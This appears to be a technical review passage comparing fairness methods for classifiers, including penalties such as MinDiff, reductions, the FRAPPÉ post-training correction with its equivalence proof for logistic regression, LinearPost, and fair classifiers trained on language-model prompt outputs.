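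Agarwal and colleagues tested reductions on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census data and law students' bar exam results. They compared it with the group-specific post-processing of Hardt and colleagues and, for demographic parity, with two ways of changing the training data. Within statistical uncertainty, reductions matched or beat every other method. Post-processing made the gap indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error than reductions had at a similar gap. The comparison did not include a fairness penalty, so it gives no direct evidence on whether reductions improves on one.

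### How FRAPPÉ turns a penalty into a correction

Post-processing methods used to be specific to one criterion or one kind of data, while a penalty can use any measure of disparity that the engineer can compute. FRAPPÉ, by Ţifrea and colleagues, applies the same penalties to a model that someone has already trained. It adds a correction T to the original score:

new score(x) = original score(x) + T(x)

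The original model stays fixed. Training adjusts only T, which can be as simple as a weighted sum of the features, to minimise

distance between the new and original predictions + λ × penalty on the new predictions

The first term replaces the prediction loss and needs no outcome labels. The second can be MinDiff's MMD or any other fairness penalty, although some of these penalties need labels. T depends on a person's features but not on S, so the corrected model can be attribute-blind. The original model can be a random forest, which MinDiff cannot train directly because forests are not trained with gradients.

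### Why the two objectives agree for logistic regression

A correction after training does not have to do worse than training the model fairly from the start. Ţifrea and colleagues prove that for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the two objectives have the same solution at every λ.

Take logistic regression with weights θ. Its average loss over n people is

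loss(θ) = F(θ) − θ·G

where F(θ) is the average of ln(1 + e^(θ·xᵢ)) and G is the average of yᵢxᵢ. The labels yᵢ appear only in G.

Ordinary training without a penalty stops at weights θ₀ where the gradient is zero. This first-order condition is

∇F(θ₀) = G

so the original weights already contain everything that the loss needs from the labels.

FRAPPÉ's distance term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far F at θ lies above the tangent drawn at θ₀:

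D(θ, θ₀) = F(θ) − F(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Replacing ∇F(θ₀) with G gives

D(θ, θ₀) = [F(θ) − θ·G] − [F(θ₀) − θ₀·G] = loss(θ) − loss(θ₀)

The last term does not depend on θ. Adding λ × penalty to both sides shows that the two objectives differ only by a constant, so the same θ minimises both. This holds for any penalty, convex or not, because the derivation assumes nothing about the penalty.

For example, suppose 30 of 100 applicants repay, and the model has only an intercept, so it gives everyone the same probability. The average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when that probability is 0.3. Raising it to 0.4 increases the loss to 0.633, a difference of 0.022. For logistic regression, the Bregman divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, and the KL divergence from 0.3 to 0.4 is also 0.022.

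### Why the proof does not cover neural networks

The proof requires a loss of the form F(θ) − θ·G, where each score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A network's scores are nonlinear in its weights, so the labels don't enter the loss through a single constant G.

The consequence is easier to see in the scores. Let pᵢ be the original model's probability for person i, and let T(xᵢ) be the correction to that person's score before the sigmoid. For any model trained with the logistic loss,

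increase in prediction loss = average KL divergence + average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) × T(xᵢ)

FRAPPÉ keeps the KL divergence and drops the last term. In logistic regression that term is zero, because the first-order condition makes the original model's errors uncorrelated with every feature and T is a weighted sum of those features. A trained network's errors may still be correlated with the inputs that T uses. If the network underestimates how often older applicants repay, raising their scores a little would lower the prediction loss, but FRAPPÉ would penalise the change.

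The same term implies that a correction should work well when the original model's errors have no pattern that T could exploit. Even an exact proof would not help with a network that has memorised its training data, because an error-rate penalty is zero on those records for a correction too. The correction would need records the network has not memorised.

### Matching curves in less time

Ţifrea and colleagues compared three penalties with their FRAPPÉ versions. The penalties were MinDiff for equal false positive rates, the density estimate of Cho and colleagues for demographic parity, and the penalty of Mary and colleagues for equalised odds. They also built a FRAPPÉ version of reductions. The original model was a three-layer network, and the correction was linear. The datasets included Adult, COMPAS, the education datasets HSLS and ENEM, and Communities and Crime, where the sensitive attribute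 is continuous. Over ten random seeds, each FRAPPÉ version produced a trade-off curve similar to that of the original method. The evidence is weakest for the penalty of Mary and colleagues, which is hard to optimise and therefore gave results that varied widely between seeds.

The time needed to produce a whole curve on Adult was:

| Penalty | Training the whole network | FRAPPÉ, including the original model |
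|---|---|---|
| MinDiff | 85.4 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Density estimate | 113.4 minutes | 14.8 minutes |

FRAPPÉ was about seven times as fast because it trained the large network once and then fitted a small correction for each λ. The saving should grow with the number of λ values and the size of the network. Changing the fairness criterion or the sensitive attribute also requires only a new correction. Someone who already knows which λ to use would save much less time, since the original model still needs training.

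FRAPPÉ using MinDiff also did well against another correction, FairProjection, which changes scores as little as possible while making them meet a fairness criterion. With random forests as the original models, FRAPPÉ could reduce the average equalised-odds gap by a further 53% on Adult, 37% on COMPAS, 32% on HSLS and 50% on ENEM, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. When very few records had group labels, FRAPPÉ did much better than MinDiff itself.

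On the Adult dataset, FRAPPÉ's correction correlated strongly with features that predict income, such as marital status and relationship, even among people of the same sex. The team considers this an advantage over corrections that depend only on the group. It also means that FRAPPÉ can reorder people within a group, so the objection to proxies applies to it as much as to an attribute-blind penalty.

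### When is a finished model good enough to correct?

A correction after training can use only the information that remains in the model's scores. Bechavod and Ligett show what can go wrong with an example in which S matches the label 90% of the time and a second feature matches it 80% of the time. Assume that half the labels are positive.

If a bank keeps only the yes-or-no decisions of the most accurate classifier, which uses S alone, no correction can recover the second feature. Everyone in a group gets the same decision, so the bank can equalise error rates only by approving the same random share of both groups. This raises the error to 50%, compared with 20% for a penalty applied during training.

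The result changes if the bank keeps the probabilities:

| | Second feature: yes | Second feature: no |
|---|---|---|
| S: yes | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| S: no | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second approves exactly the people with a "yes" on the second feature. The correction now has the same 20% error as the penalty, with equal error rates across the two groups.

In theory, post-processing can produce the best possible fair classifier when it has the true probabilities. Xian and Zhao report that Woodworth and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which it does worse because the available models are too limited to represent those probabilities. They also cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt, which found that post-processing gave better trade-offs than other methods on real data. Xian and Zhao take this result as a sign that ordinary training usually produces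 adequate scores.

Xian and Zhao offer a method of their own, LinearPost, which does not need S at prediction time. It trains one model for the outcome and another for the person's group, both without any fairness term. For demographic parity with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it approves an applicant when

p > q × (threshold for group A) + (1 − q) × (threshold for group B)

where p is the estimated probability of repayment and q is the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group A. This is the same kind of rule that Song and colleagues derived for an ideal penalty. LinearPost finds the thresholds by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly, so it avoids local minima.

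The method also guarantees a limit on the actual gap. If the allowed gap is α and the group model's error, on a suitable scale, is ε, the actual gap is at most α + ε, apart from sampling error. An inaccurate group model need not widen the gap if its probabilities are right on average among people with the same predictions. Accuracy is harder to guarantee when α is small. With ε = 0.01, the bound on the additional classification error is 0.18 at α = 0.10, but it is 1 at α = 0.01, which is uninformative because the additional error can never exceed 1.

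### What direct comparisons found

Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost and two other corrections with reductions and adversarial training. They tested the methods on Adult, COMPAS, a larger set of US census records, and 393,423 short biographies to be classified into 28 occupations. None of the methods received S at prediction time. The underlying models ranged from logistic regression to BERT, a language model from 2018. The results are averages over five random seeds.

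Training with a fairness objective could give higher accuracy than post-processing, but in most cases it could not make the fairness gaps as small, particularly when there were more than two classes. The results for more than two classes cover only adversarial training, because the reductions method handles only yes-or-no decisions. The team attributes the larger gaps to optimisation problems. Adversarial training was unstable, and reductions, which took the longest to run, had only 50 rounds to converge and might have done better with more. The comparison did not include MinDiff.

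These findings agree with the 2018 results more than a simple ranking of methods would suggest. In both studies, post-processing reached the smallest gaps and training-time methods were sometimes more accurate, so the choice depends on how small the gap needs to be. The 2018 results are a poor guide to which method is best now, because Agarwal and colleagues tested a post-processing method that needs S at prediction time, and several newer ones don't need it.

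On the Adult dataset, the prejudice remover did worse than the two-naive-Bayes method, and group-specific thresholds did better than a multi-gradient method. Neither result shows that a well-tuned modern penalty would do worse than a correction after training with the same access to the sensitive attribute S.

The curves for FRAPPÉ suggest why rankings between the two families are unstable. If the same penalty gives about the same curve during and after training, a difference between two published methods may come from the penalty, the base model or access to S. A fair comparison has to hold all three constant.

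A standard correction that tries only minimum thresholds can also miss the best rule when a decision helps some people and harms others. Wilms and Heitz consider a treatment that benefits patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. They aim to narrow the difference in average benefit between two groups. In a simulated population, the best rule for narrowing it below about 0.18 set a maximum probability of disease for one group instead of a minimum, so the patients in that group who were less likely to have the disease received the treatment. A penalty on average benefit could find this rule, but with a complex model, developers might not notice that it was favouring the less likely cases.

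### Classifiers built on language models

Many developers now classify text or records by prompting a large language model. If the model is available only through an online service, they cannot add a penalty to its training, but they can still train a small fair classifier on its answers.

Xian and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, all well behind the models available in late 2026. For the Adult data, they asked each model whether a person earns more than $50,000. In two more prompts, they asked for the person's sex, first supposing that the income is above that amount and then supposing that it is not. They combined the model's probabilities for the possible answers into four numbers, one for each pairing of sex and income. They then adjusted these numbers to fit labelled records and used the results as the features of a small classifier. If a service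 does not reveal probabilities, a developer can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

The team trained the small classifiers with MinDiff, reductions or LinearPost on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, census records, biographies and Civil Comments. For MinDiff they used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, a Gaussian kernel of length 0.1, and 17 penalty weights from 0 to 10. They also extended the penalty to more than two groups, by comparing each group's distribution with the overall one, and to more than two classes, by comparing the whole list of class probabilities. MinDiff could then handle the 28 occupations, which reductions cannot.

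All three methods generally did better than choosing at random between the ordinary classifier's prediction and a constant one. The answers to prompts were also better features than the language model's embeddings, the long lists of numbers it uses internally to represent a text. On Adult, the prompts gave four numbers per record, while the smallest model's embeddings had 4,096. In a separate test with LinearPost, the four numbers worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 training records, but embeddings did better when there were many more.

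On Civil Comments, the goal was to equalise false positive rates across comments about different religions. With embeddings as features, MinDiff produced accurate classifiers but a poor trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the gaps in those rates were small. The area under the trade-off curve, the usual summary, would have hidden this because accurate classifiers with wide gaps add a lot of area. Xian and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the small-gap end of every curve.

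They do not explain the weakness. Overfitting is one possibility, since a hidden layer of 512 units on 4,096 inputs has about two million weights and the training set had 20,000 comments. The penalty may have vanished on the training data, as it does in over-parameterised image networks. Some combinations of religions may also have been too rare to estimate MMD reliably in each batch. The problem arose with embeddings, so it is not evidence against using MinDiff on a few prompted probabilities.

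Leaving out the prompts about group membership also made the results worse in nearly all cases. The exceptions were on COMPAS, the biographies and Civil Comments. On COMPAS, the language model could hardly identify race from the record, with a balanced accuracy of 66%, so the prompts added little. In the biographies, the predicted occupations alone revealed a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%.

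Other researchers have changed more of the system. According to Xian and colleagues, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used FRAPPÉ's method to train a fair final layer for prompt-based decisions. Cherepanova and colleagues (2024) added a fairness penalty to prompt tuning, which learns part of the model's input while the model stays fixed. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, so they do not work with closed services.

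### Which conditions favour each approach?

The choice of method depends first on whether the developer can train the model. A developer who can't is limited to correcting the model's outputs or training something small on top of them. When training is possible, all the methods are available and the amount of computation matters more. A full penalty sweep trains one model per penalty weight, and the reductions method trains one per round. Post-processing needs only one compute-intensive model, so it is the practical choice for a developer who wants to explore many compromises or several fairness criteria.

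The next question is what the system may know about the people it judges:

| Method | Needs S in training | Needs S for each decision | Predicts S for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty such as MinDiff | Yes | No | No |
| Reductions | Yes | No | No |
| FRAPPÉ | Yes | No | No |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes | No |
| LinearPost without S | Yes | No | Yes |

If S is available and the law allows its use, group thresholds are simple, transparent and hard to improve on. If S is unavailable, LinearPost has to estimate it, and Ţifrea and colleagues consider such guesses about individuals ethically undesirable. Penalties, reductions and FRAPPÉ avoid an explicit guess, although the resulting model may still rely on features that reveal the group.

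A developer who must keep the gap below a stated limit should prefer a method that measures the gap in decisions. Reductions has the strongest theoretical support, if randomised decisions are acceptable. Post-processing usually reaches a very small gap more easily, and LinearPost can drop its small random element if approximate equality is enough. Only a test on new records from each group can show whether the deployed system stays within the limit.

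Penalties on whole distributions are most useful when the threshold may change. Xian and Zhao acknowledge that LinearPost's decisions do not stay fair if a bank later changes its approval rate, so the bank would have to refit the correction. If MinDiff has closely matched a model's score distributions between groups, the model can keep its gap small at other thresholds too. FRAPPÉ with the same penalty offers this benefit without retraining the original model.

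A developer can also combine the methods by using a moderate penalty to make the model rely less on features that reveal the group, then setting the final thresholds on separate data. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with group thresholds on CelebA.
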